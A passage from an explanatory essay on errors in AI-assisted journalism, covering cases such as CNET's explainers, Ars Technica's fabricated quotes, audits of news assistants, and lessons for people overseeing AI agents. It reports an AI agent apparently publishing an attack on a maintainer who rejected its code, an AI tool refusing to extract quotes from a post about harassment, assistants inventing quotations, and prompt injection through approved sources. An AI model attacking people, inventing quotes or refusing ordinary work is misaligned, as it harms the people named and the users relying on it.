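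A publisher can't estimate how often its pipeline will fail from a collection of failures. iMediaEthics quotes a report that Quakebot had covered hundreds of earthquakes since 2014 and that the 1925 alert led to its first known major mistake. One serious error in several hundred stories would be a good record for any newsroom, although smaller mistakes may have gone unnoticed. Apple hasn't disclosed how many complaints it received about its summaries. Without that number and the total number of summaries, nobody outside the company can tell whether false headlines were common or were rare but widely noticed.

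The errors that become public also aren't typical. Anyone can see that a mascot's name is missing, but if ScoreStream had the wrong score for a match between two small schools, only people who were there would know. Dull, plausible mistakes like that may never appear on Press Gazette's list.

The cases also do not prove that an editor would have prevented the errors. CNET and Ars Technica had editors and still published mistakes involving AI. The cases can show which kinds of error are possible when the inputs are good, but not how often those errors occur. To measure that, researchers have to compare a sample of outputs with their sources, whether or not anyone has complained about them.

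### Seven kinds of error, in newsrooms and in agents

Some of the mistakes fit more than one category below. For example, the USGS system lost the date of the 1925 earthquake, so for the Los Angeles Times the mistake was also an error in a trusted source.

| Kind of error | Newsroom case | Could an input check have caught it? | A similar error by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error inside a trusted source | False earthquakes in the USGS feed | Yes, by checking each alert as it arrived | A supplier's price list has a misplaced decimal point, and the agent places an order from it |
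| Invention | Made-up quotes in the Post's podcasts | No | The agent promises a customer a refund that company policy doesn't offer |
| Distortion through shortening | "Netanyahu arrested" | No | The agent shortens "pay after the inspection" to "pay" in its notes, then pays early |
| Wrong attribution | Nadal named in another player's story; Sports Illustrated's invented reviewers | Not for Nadal; yes for the reviewers | The agent records that the finance director approved a purchase when an assistant had only asked about it |
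| Lost date or context | The 1925 earthquake; Littler's semi-final reported as the final | Yes for the earthquake; no for Littler | The agent finds a three-year-old request to close an account and closes it today |
| Template failure on unusual data | Unfilled mascot names in Gannett's reports | Only if the mascot was missing from the data | An invoice has no due date, so the agent treats it as overdue and adds a late fee |
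| Offensive placement or tone | Microsoft's poll beside a report of a death | No, though a rule could have kept polls off such stories | The agent sends a cheerful upgrade offer to a customer who wrote to report a death in the family |

"Yes" in the table means checking the individual item. Approving the USGS as a source did not stop the 1925 alert, because the approval came years before the alert arrived. A simple program could have rejected any alert with a future date, and a person could have checked the others against the USGS website. Publishers often approve a source carefully but don't check the items it sends, since they approve the source once while new items arrive every day.

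An input check can also catch an invention if it was made in someone else's pipeline. The fictional books were a generation error for the freelancer but a source error for the Sun-Times, which could have caught it by reading what it had bought. Likewise, a company that buys work from other people's agents can check that work before its own agent uses it.

Selection can prevent generation errors more crudely by keeping out material that the pipeline handles badly. Apple did this when it switched off summaries for news apps, which stopped the accurate headlines as well as the false ones. An operator could similarly have an agent pass any message that mentions a death or a legal claim to a person instead of answering it. This only works for material that someone has already recognised as risky, and few people would have included darts results before December 2024.

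Prompt injection, with its hostile instructions hidden in a document, can get in through an approved source too.

The template failure is the easiest of the seven to stop before release, and stopping it doesn't require a person. A program that searched each sports report for leftover brackets would have caught the missing mascots, and a similar one could hold back any invoice with an empty field. Such a program can't tell whether a quote is genuine without the original article, and even then a person has to decide whether a shortened version is still fair.

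The Sacramento Bee's earthquake posts show why an automated pipeline needs a way to handle corrections that arrive after it has acted. For example, if a supplier emails a wrong price on Monday and corrects it on Tuesday, an agent that ordered on Monday needs a way to link the correction to that order. Otherwise the company may not discover the error until the goods arrive.

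## Newsroom failures where an editor was in place

An editor may not be enough to prevent errors like the unfilled mascot names and invented podcast quotes. Several publishers published errors even though their staff reviewed AI-assisted work or were required to. In some of these cases, a reviewer could have found the mistake by opening a document one click away. Other editors worked hard on an article without realising that its author was invented.

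### CNET's explainers

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began using AI to draft short articles about personal finance. Editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo wrote in CNET's account of the test that editors wrote the outlines, then "expanded, added to and edited the AI drafts before publishing". She had earlier promised that an editor with expertise in the topic had fact-checked every story. The site published 77 of the stories and corrected 41 after an audit, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*.

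The audit followed Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023), which examined an explainer on compound interest that Guglielmo herself had highlighted. It contained these mistakes, among others:

- A saver who deposits $10,000 at 3 percent interest would supposedly earn $10,300 in the first year. She would earn $300.
- A $25,000 car loan at 4 percent would supposedly cost a flat $1,000 in interest every year. Borrowers owe interest only on what they haven't yet repaid, so with monthly payments over five years the total is about $2,600, not $5,000.
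- A one-year certificate of deposit, a savings product that ties up money for a fixed period, would supposedly compound only once. Futurism found banks whose certificates compounded daily or monthly.

The first two errors are easy to miss because the arithmetic is correct. An editor who multiplies $10,000 by 1.03 gets $10,300, which is the right balance, and only the word "earn" makes the sentence false. Similarly, 4 percent of $25,000 is $1,000. To find these errors, the editor has to think about what the numbers describe.

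Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023) that the CNET case was "primarily an editorial failure" if editors had checked the stories as CNET said. He wondered whether the text's authoritative tone had made them less careful, which would be a form of automation bias. Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* argued that editors normally assume a writer has tried to get the facts right, but with AI text they have to doubt every phrase. CNET was also publishing up to twelve of these articles in a day. These explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have studied how the editors worked.

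CNET's editors apparently had no source to check the drafts against, since CNET only later promised to add citations for some kinds of information. They could still have checked the figures with an online loan calculator, as Futurism did. Readers were less able to catch the errors, because people who need a basic explanation of compound interest are unlikely to notice when the explanation is wrong.

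Some of the corrections replaced phrases that CNET admitted were "not entirely original". The editors had a plagiarism checker, but Guglielmo wrote that in a handful of stories either they hadn't used it properly or it had missed the copied wording.

CNET's auditors found problems in 41 of 77 AI-drafted stories, or 53 percent. In Maier's study of American newspapers, the people in the stories found a factual error in 48 percent of them. The two figures measure different things, because CNET's auditors also counted vague language and incomplete company names. Stories based on interviews also offer more chances for mistakes than a basic explainer does. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat CNET's figure as proof that AI drafts were far worse than ordinary journalism.

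The audit is valuable because staff rechecked the whole batch instead of waiting for complaints. The team that had published the errors found many more once it looked for them, so it was capable of catching at least some. This suggests that the editors missed those errors because of how they read the first time, and perhaps because they had little time.

### Quotations that nobody compared with the original

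On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular open-source project. He had rejected code from what appeared to be an AI agent, which then apparently published an attack on him. The story included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog, but he pointed out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had never written them. Ars Technica hadn't contacted him.

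Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints an explanation by Benj Edwards, one of the story's two authors. He was working from bed with a fever and tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog post. The tool refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. He never checked his notes against the post, and his co-author trusted him to have the quotes right.

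404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one of the invented quotes, which said that communities of volunteers need new "tools and norms" to cope with autonomous systems. Shambaugh might well have written something like that, so an editor who read only the story had no reason to question it. An editor could have found that the phrase was missing from Shambaugh's blog post by searching the post, which was only a couple of pages long and linked from the story. Neither Edwards nor the editor-in-chief explained in their statements what editing the story had received.

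The site withdrew the story that afternoon and apologised on Sunday. Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month, according to Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. In April, Ars Technica published a policy that forbids reporters from using AI to extract or summarise anything they will attribute to a named source, and requires them to tell their editors when they have used AI on a story. The first rule removes the step that led to this error, and the second gives editors some idea of what to check.

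The New York Times made a similar mistake two months later. On 14 April it quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, calling members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats", a word he hadn't used. The newspaper's Canada bureau chief had asked an AI tool for his latest remarks, and the tool had returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like quotations from it. These were actually a summary of his views, a spokesperson told Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. Poilievre had said that constituents should be able to petition to remove such members, and he said it in April, not in March as the story claimed.

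The reporter therefore had the original video, but she or an editor would have had to watch it, and the supposed transcript made this seem unnecessary. The link beside the quotation may also have been reassuring, like the citations in Mitchell and colleagues' list of shortcuts.

A reader noticed the error almost immediately. On 15 April she asked the reporter on the social network Bluesky where the quote came from, because she couldn't find it in Poilievre's March speeches. The Times didn't correct the story until 1 May. Its spokesperson explained that the reporter didn't use Bluesky regularly. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that by then the newspaper had also printed the quote on page A7.

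Software could do much of this checking. A program that searched the source for each quotation, word for word, would have flagged the invented quotes in the Ars Technica story if someone had given it the blog post. To catch the one in the Times, it would have needed a transcript from somewhere other than the tool that made up the quote. The same check would work on an AI agent that reports what a supplier has promised. The operator could require the agent to copy the promise from the supplier's email, and have a separate program confirm that the sentence is there. A person would still have to decide whether the agent had quoted it in context.

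### A book review with borrowed language

The Times had also published Alex Preston's review of the novel *Watching Over Her* on 6 January 2026. In late March a reader told the newspaper that it resembled a review the Guardian had published the previous August, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026). Preston admitted that he had used an AI tool on his draft and hadn't noticed the language it had taken from the Guardian, which an editor could not have found by comparing the review with the book.

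FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review and accidentally plagiarizes* (2026) shows that both reviewers called a character lazy and Machiavellian and described the novel as a love song to "a country of contradictions". An editor could have read the whole novel and found these descriptions fair. Only a comparison with the earlier review would have revealed the copying, and Preston's editors may not have known that review existed. A plagiarism checker might have found it, though CNET had one and still published copied text. A reader noticed the resemblance and reported it after almost three months.

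### Summaries checked by people who knew the story

Bloomberg's journalists had a much easier comparison to make, because the AI was summarising their own articles. The company adds AI-written bullet points to some of its stories. By late March 2025 it had corrected at least three dozen of that year's summaries, according to the New York Times, quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). In one case the article was right about when President Trump would announce car tariffs, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader round of tariffs. The Washington Times (2025) found that another summary wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans.

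Bloomberg replied that 99 percent of the summaries met its editorial standards and that its journalists had full control over whether one appeared. Both statements could be true, but a 1 percent failure rate across thousands of summaries still means dozens of bad ones, and a journalist who can remove a summary hasn't necessarily compared it with the article first. Similarly, a "cancel" button in an agent's harness lets the operator stop an action but doesn't ensure that the operator has checked it.

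McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, required reporters to review the versions of their stories that its Content Scaling Agent rewrote for different audiences. A company negotiator told the reporters' union that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the Bee published a rewritten story about several women's allegations against a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, according to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review. The reporters on the original story had reviewed the new version and missed the error.

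McClatchy's account is milder. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor later changed a line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The newspaper didn't print a correction. On either account, the people who knew the material best approved a sentence that someone else soon found faulty. People who already know which witness said what may read the right meaning into an ambiguous sentence. That is an argument for Russial's independent copy editor, who would have had to ask which witness was meant.

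The Daily Beast gave AI a similar job, writing the 150-word news summaries the site calls "cheats". Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the site's guardrails.

### Reviews that happened only on paper

Sometimes the rules required a review but nobody did it properly. In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken published an AI-written fact box that listed the wrong prizes and books for an author. Its procedures always required human control and approval, but the newspaper admitted that staff hadn't done this properly. Tobitt's list of AI mistakes for Press Gazette includes several others that look like nobody read the copy before publication. The Telegraph apparently left in a paragraph in which a chatbot offered "two additional subheads" for an article about Trump and Xi Jinping. Marie Claire Australia published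 a chatbot's remark that its new version of a sentence felt "more magazine-style".

Anyone who read the final versions of those articles should have questioned such lines. Perhaps an editor read an earlier version and the reporter pasted in the new text afterwards. Marie Claire's publisher insisted that its journalists commission, edit and publish its content. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work would make the equivalent mistake by approving a draft and then letting the agent revise it before sending. A harness can prevent this by releasing only the version that the person approved.

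These cases also affect the worked example, where setting *q* at a half assumes that the volunteer opens every draft. If she skips one week in four, average *q* falls to 0.375, even if she is just as careful in the other three.

### Authors who did not exist

Editors can also be wrong about who wrote an article. In May 2025, Wired published a story credited to a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard, and took it down soon afterwards because she made an unusual request about payment. Wired then looked more closely at the details and concluded that the story was an AI fabrication. Business Insider had published two essays under the same name. After Press Gazette reported on Blanchard in August, Business Insider investigated its other contributors and removed 38 essays in total.

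Wired admitted that Blanchard's story "did not go through a proper fact-check process" or get a final edit from a senior editor, though first-time contributors should generally get both. So the case is poor evidence that fact-checking fails to catch invented stories.

Nicholas Hune-Brown, the executive editor of The Local in Toronto, checked Victoria Goldiee's claims after accepting her pitch. He had begun to doubt that she lived in the city, because the publications she listed were so widely scattered and she claimed to have done several interviews already. A doctor she named and people quoted in her earlier articles told him they had never spoken to her. Four publications, including the Guardian, removed her work. Hune-Brown thought her Guardian essay was "a good ChatGPT piece" and could see why anyone would be fooled by it.

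The Mississippi Free Press learned that its columnist was fake from the name on an invoice. An editor elsewhere had already caught the same writer's deception before publishing anything. Science magazine took three months to discover that it had published an article by someone impersonating Caroline Williams, a real freelance journalist. Its editors found out when they saw the real Williams's warnings online. Two of the article's quotes had already appeared in other writers' stories, so searching for them before publication might have alerted the editors.

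Editing may have made that fraud harder to spot. The real Williams called the original draft "dry, clunky and badly written", but said Science's editors made it publishable over several rounds of work. The Canadian magazine Policy Options also published an apparently invented writer, Daniel Robson. Its editor-in-chief, Les Perreaux, was reassured when Robson cooperated with nearly a month of feedback and editing. Perreaux had also trusted Robson because other Canadian outlets had published him. He called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential."

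A payment request, an invoice, another outlet's investigation or a warning from the real person alerted the outlets that published these writers. None of the outlets seems to have become suspicious because of the published text. AI can produce a convincing article in seconds, while a bank account in the right name or a face on a video call takes more effort to fake. Robson refused a video call with the news site Türkiye Today. The Ottawa Citizen now requires new opinion writers to meet one of its journalists in person and pose for a photograph. Science's managing news editor plans to rely more on phone and video calls but warned that this is "probably not a perfect system either."

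A company whose agent pays invoices faces much the same problem. A forged invoice can be perfectly worded, so comparing its bank account with the one on file is more useful than reading the invoice closely.

### What the reviewers could have compared

| Case | What a reviewer could have compared the text with | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| CNET's interest explainer | No cited source, but loan calculators and banks' websites | Another publication |
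| Ars Technica's quotes | A short blog post linked in the story | The man misquoted, and readers |
| New York Times, Poilievre | A video of the speech | A reader |
| New York Times, book review | Only a rival review, which the editors may not have known about | A reader |
| Bloomberg's summaries | The full article | Not reported |
| McClatchy's rewritten story | The original story and the reporters' own notes | An editor, by the company's account |
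| Politiken's fact box | Lists of the author's books and prizes | Not reported |
| Blanchard at Wired | The people and places in the story, if a checker could find them | Wired, after a payment request |
| Goldiee at the Guardian and elsewhere | The people she quoted | An editor at another publication |
| The false Williams at Science | Earlier articles containing two of the quotes, and the real Williams | The real Williams |

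In most of these cases the reviewer had the original source or could have found it in a few minutes, so a better procedure could have caught many of the errors without better editors. These cases also show that giving a reviewer access to the source isn't enough. In the newsletter example, the volunteer could have all of the council's minutes and still approve the false report about the library if she reads only the draft.

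### Errors that editors caught

This list leaves out the errors that editors caught. When an editor deletes an invented quotation before publication, usually only she and the reporter know, so the failures listed here can't measure how well editing works.

A few cases where editors caught the problem have become public, mostly because the editors chose to talk about them. The Grind, a Toronto magazine, delayed its food issue in June 2025 after its editors realised that a writer who had described two local restaurants in detail didn't live in Canada. The writer admitted that the people and places were "fictional composites". The editors then checked their other commissions and strongly suspected that seven were AI-written. When they asked for sources, some of the writers supplied fake phone numbers. In this case the text did help the editors, who noticed that the drafts were all "too neat,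 too vague" and used American spelling.

Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, was suspicious of a pitch from Blanchard and alerted Press Gazette, which is how her other articles came to light. The false Williams sent messages to at least six publications within a few months, and Science is the only one known to have published her. The others may have spotted the fraud or just not wanted the story.

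Der Spiegel's checkers made 1,153 corrections to one issue, but there is no similar count for errors in AI drafts. CNET could have produced one by keeping every draft and comparing it with the published version. Combined with the errors the audit found, that count would have given an upper limit on the share of errors its editors caught, since the audit may have missed some too. People who run agents can collect these figures more easily than most newsrooms could, because the harness can save each draft automatically and they need to audit only a random sample of what they release.

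### When European law accepts review instead of a label

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they use AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the disclosure requirement applies.

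The article doesn't define how thorough the review has to be. If compound interest counts as a matter of public interest, CNET's explainers would probably have qualified for the exemption, because an editor had reviewed each one and the site took responsibility for them. McClatchy's rewritten story would probably have qualified too. Politiken would have had a harder time claiming the exemption for its fact box, because it admitted that its staff didn't do the required check properly.

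In December 2025 the European Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice on labelling AI content. It asked publishers who rely on the exemption to record who was responsible for the text, how they organised the review, and when they approved the text and in which version. The final wording may differ. Such a record would make it harder to claim a review that never took place, and noting the version would help identify text pasted in after the edit. The record wouldn't show whether the editor opened the source or read only the draft, unless publishers also noted which statements they had checked and against what.

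## Error rates when machines summarise sound sources, and the cost of checking

Unlike Apple's false headlines and the other newsroom failures, an audit can give an error rate because people judge every output in a set. Two large audits have tested how AI assistants handle good journalism.

### Two audits by broadcasters

The BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity by asking them questions about the news. It gave the assistants access to its website and asked them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists who were experts in the topics reviewed the answers and found a significant problem in 51 percent. Nine in ten answers had at least some problem, according to *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025).

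Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 19 percent of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Of the quotations that the assistants took from BBC articles, 13 percent differed from the original or didn't appear in the article.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, then worked with the BBC on a larger version of the BBC's audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which covers 22 organisations in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the organisations put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of the four assistants. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the researchers did not choose them for difficulty. As in the earlier audit, the researchers used each prompt to ask the assistant to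 draw on the broadcaster's own journalism where possible.

Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a point of view that the source didn't contain. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams at each organisation then rechecked every significant problem.

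The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and a problem of any size in 81 percent. The table is based on the counts in the study's appendix.

| Share of answers with a significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Factual accuracy, apart from quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
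| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Inaccurate use of the broadcaster's own content | 9% | 11% | 10% | 12% | 11% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. About 34 percent of the other assistants' answers had a significant problem. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the others, but it often cited no source or cited a page that didn't support what it had written. That made it the worst of the four for anyone who had to verify an answer, though someone who only wanted a correct one might reasonably have preferred it.

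The assistants improved between the two audits. Among answers the BBC judged, the share with a significant problem fell from 51 percent of 362 to 37 percent of 237, and the share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31 to 25 percent. Two changes in the method make the size of the improvement uncertain. The BBC's own audit used paid versions of three assistants, while the later one used free versions, which may have put them at a disadvantage. But the EBU had to choose its questions further in advance, which probably meant fewer of the fast-moving stories that assistants are known to handle poorly.

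Nobody seems to have repeated the study in 2026. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* by DW, one of the participating broadcasters, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the 45 percent describes the free assistants of spring 2025 and is probably too high for the best current ones.

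The British charity Full Fact has begun a separate series of tests. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact used different questions and criteria from the EBU, so its results can't be used to extend the EBU's trend.

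### Choosing the wrong article and misreading the right one

An assistant that searches the web does two of the jobs in the newsletter example, selecting the sources and then writing from them, and it can make mistakes in either.

Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a 2006 BBC article that may have been accurate when it appeared. Asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again in May 2025. Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute with material from a satirical Radio France segment. These answers relied on outdated or satirical sources, so an editor who only compared each answer with its source might have found that they matched.

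Other mistakes were generation errors, in which the assistant had a suitable article but misreported it. Perplexity quoted the leader of a British trade union as complaining of "drastic pay reductions", but her words in the BBC article it cited were "savage pay cuts". ChatGPT claimed that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still in progress. The BBC journalist who judged the answer called it unfair to the police and expected it to lead to a complaint.

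The EBU's questionnaire allows a rough estimate of how common the generation errors were. Journalists found a significant inaccuracy in 464 cases, and in 288 of these they recorded that the assistant had inaccurately reproduced their own organisation's content. About 2,200 answers used that content, so around 13 percent of them misreported it in a way that could mislead readers. The estimate leaves out articles by other publishers, which the assistants presumably misread too.

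Ordinary users may also get worse sources than the auditors did, because many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the audit. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which tested chatbots with questions based on BBC News, notes that companies that respect the BBC's restrictions may find its articles harder to retrieve than less protected ones. It also shows that the test format can affect accuracy. The chatbots mostly chose among five answers, and their accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percent in a one-day trial where they had to answer freely.

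To measure generation errors alone, a researcher has to supply the document and compare the output with it.

### Summaries of a supplied article

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) checked news summaries produced by web browsers with built-in AI against the original articles. A language model divided each summary into sentences that made sense on their own, then classified each sentence as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or impossible to verify from it. People validated the model's classifications.

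In an average summary, the source article fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. It neither fully supported nor contradicted the remaining sentences, nearly 15 percent of the total. Some of those may have been true background from the model's training data, and others may have been invented. The study concludes that the summaries were more accurate than earlier manual audits had suggested.

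The gap is smaller than it looks because the EBU counted a whole answer as faulty if it had one significant problem, while the browser study counted sentences. A low error rate per sentence can still mean a fairly high rate per document. If a summary has ten sentences and each has an independent 2.5 percent chance of contradicting the article, about 22 percent of summaries will contain at least one contradiction. Errors probably cluster in difficult articles, which would make the share lower, and many contradictions will be too small to mislead anyone.

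The newsletter has about 60 sentences a week. At an error rate of 2.5 percent, one or two of them would contradict the council's documents each week, or about 75 in a year of fifty issues. The worked example assumed 50 generation errors a year, so that guess was the right order of magnitude. The actual number could be higher because council papers are longer and less clearly written than news articles, or lower with a better model.

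Another nine sentences a week would contain something the documents didn't fully support. These may take the volunteer longest to check. She can stop as soon as she finds the passage when a sentence matches the minutes, but she has to search everything the agent read to be sure that a claim appears nowhere.

### Conclusions broader than the evidence

A summary can also mislead even when every sentence has some basis in the source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts to find summaries that drew broader conclusions. For example, a paper might report that a treatment helped the patients in one trial, while the summary might say that the treatment works.

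When summarising scientific research, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Some chatbots were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as people, according to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse, and newer models did worse than older ones.

That last result compares models available by early 2025, so newer models may differ. The effect of asking for accuracy suggests that an instruction is not a safe replacement for a check, but an operator could easily test whether the effect still holds for a current model. The figures don't contradict the browser study's much lower ones. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a particular kind of exaggeration in scientific texts, where the limits of a finding matter a great deal, while the browser study checked whether an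 article supported the facts in each sentence.

The agent has many chances to make this error when it summarises the council's papers. Suppose a report states that traffic fell by 8 percent in March on the two streets where the council had counters, and the newsletter says that traffic in the town is falling. The volunteer could open the report, find the 8 percent and approve the sentence. She would catch the error only if she noticed that the agent had left out the month and the two streets. A program that looks for contradictions may miss it too, since traffic in the rest of the town might also be falling.

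### Checking times in Norway

If every issue contains an error or two, we also need to know how long they take to find. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations. He directs a media technology research centre at the University of Bergen, which Schibsted Media and the regional daily Bergens Tidende help to fund, and he is preparing a grant application with the third organisation, a small local paper called Fjell-Ljom. He discloses these ties and reports that none of the three had measured how long checking takes. The times below are estimates by people who have some interest in the system working well.

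At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, which Schibsted owns, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of the roughly 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

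The second model's rejections spare journalists from reading some bad suggestions, but the rejection rate alone doesn't show how many bad suggestions got through or how many good ones the model rejected. The rate also covers headlines and search terms, so it isn't an error rate for summaries.

Bergens Tidende does use AI for summaries. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, which AI is not currently allowed to write. Once a story is finished, a model writes a short version, the reporter checks it, and an editor checks it again. The paper's development editor estimates that:

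- a reporter needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version
- the editor's check adds a minute or two
- a reporter would need three to five minutes to write the short version by hand
- about one short version in ten needs a fix.

At their slowest, the two checks together take about four minutes, as long as writing the summary by hand. But if an editor would have read a handwritten summary anyway, only the reporter's check adds time, and the newspaper saves at least a minute per story. With 20 stories a day, it saves between 20 minutes and an hour and a half.

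Most fixes correct clumsy grammar or a summary that the reporter thinks missed the most important point. The editor says invented facts "almost never" appear, and the paper knows of no critical mistake it has published in one of these summaries.

Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common". She was talking about AI-generated content in general, and he thinks both accounts can be right. Summarising a finished story is a narrow task that may produce fewer errors, and a reporter who knows the material may spot them faster. He says he can't separate the two explanations.

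*Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026) explains that Fjell-Ljom's editors tested AI on hundreds of stories and concluded that a good model isn't enough and the newsroom has to control the workflow.

### How much a few seconds can catch

Trattner argues that checking takes little effort because it falls to the one person who already knows the right answer. This is persuasive as far as speed goes. A reporter who spent the morning at a council meeting knows that the council postponed its decision on the library, so she will spot the mistake as she reads the summary. The volunteer has to find the minutes and then look through them for the right item and sentence.

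It is less clear that the reporter catches everything. The one-in-ten figure estimates the problems reporters find, and nobody at Bergens Tidende has counted the ones they miss. If a short version has four sentences, the browser study's rate would put a contradiction in almost one in ten short versions, on top of any problems with grammar or emphasis. Perhaps the newspaper's summaries are much better than the ones in that study, which is plausible because the task is narrow and the newsroom has been able to refine it. Or perhaps some small contradictions get past a reader who spends only seconds checking. Knowing the material doesn't always prevent this, since McClatchy reporters approved a rewritten version of their own story that mixed up the women's experiences.

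Bergens Tidende could find out by planting errors in a few dozen short versions, then measuring how many each check catches and how long it takes. Before publishing those versions, it would have to remove any planted errors that both checks missed.

### Reviewers who didn't do the work

Trattner cites two surveys of office workers to show what happens when the reviewer starts from nothing. The software company Workday surveyed 3,200 people who use AI at large companies and found that rework took up nearly 40 percent of the time AI had saved. Researchers at BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 American employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't, and reported that each piece took nearly two hours to deal with.

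Both results fit his explanation, but they are weak evidence for it. People were estimating their own time, usually on documents much longer than a news summary, as Trattner acknowledges. The two hours are also the time spent on a piece of work that turned out to be bad, while the Bergens Tidende estimate of seconds to minutes covers all the summaries, most of which are fine. Nobody appears to have run a fair test, which would give the same summaries to the reporters who wrote the stories and to colleagues who hadn't read them, then compare the time they took and the errors they found.

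The broadcasters' audit is a less direct comparison. Its reviewers were professional journalists, but they had not written the answers and often hadn't reported the stories. The 271 journalists judged the 2,709 answers to the shared questions and another 353 to questions of local interest, or about eleven answers each. The EBU doesn't give the hours, but it calls the work "intensive and time-consuming" and says the method would have to change before anyone could use it regularly. It also warns that members of the public who want to check an answer face sources that don't support it and "the sheer time it takes to disentangle and check the claims".

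The assistants' answers gave reviewers little help in deciding what to check. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, and several broadcasters complained that the assistants sounded just as confident when they were wrong. A reporter can rely on her memory to pick out the doubtful sentences, but a reviewer without that knowledge has to treat every sentence as doubtful or guess which ones are.

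Readers are unlikely to catch the remaining errors. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

The reporter at Bergens Tidende can check the summary in seconds only because she has already done hours of reporting, which the newspaper would have paid for with or without the summary. If the newspaper later let AI write the articles as well, she would lose the knowledge that lets her check so quickly. Someone who gives an agent a pile of documents because she has no time to read them lacks that knowledge from the start, and reading them first would take the time the agent was meant to save.

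Sometimes another person already has it, as the council's clerk did with the library item. If the volunteer sent each item to the officer who wrote its source document, checking twenty items at two minutes each would take the officers 40 minutes in total and the volunteer almost no time. The officers would probably notice the missing words about the two streets with traffic counters. They would be much less likely to complain that the newsletter had left out an awkward decision, so the volunteer should spend some of the time she saves looking for omissions.

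## Experiments on people who oversee AI agents

A reporter in Bergen who checks a short version of her own story already knows what it should say. People who supervise AI agents often have to judge a plan, a purchase or a command without that knowledge. Researchers have started to test how well they do this, using agents with planted or already known mistakes. The researchers can therefore calculate the share of mistakes that supervisors catch, which hardly any newsroom study could do.

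### Reviewing the plan, the steps or both

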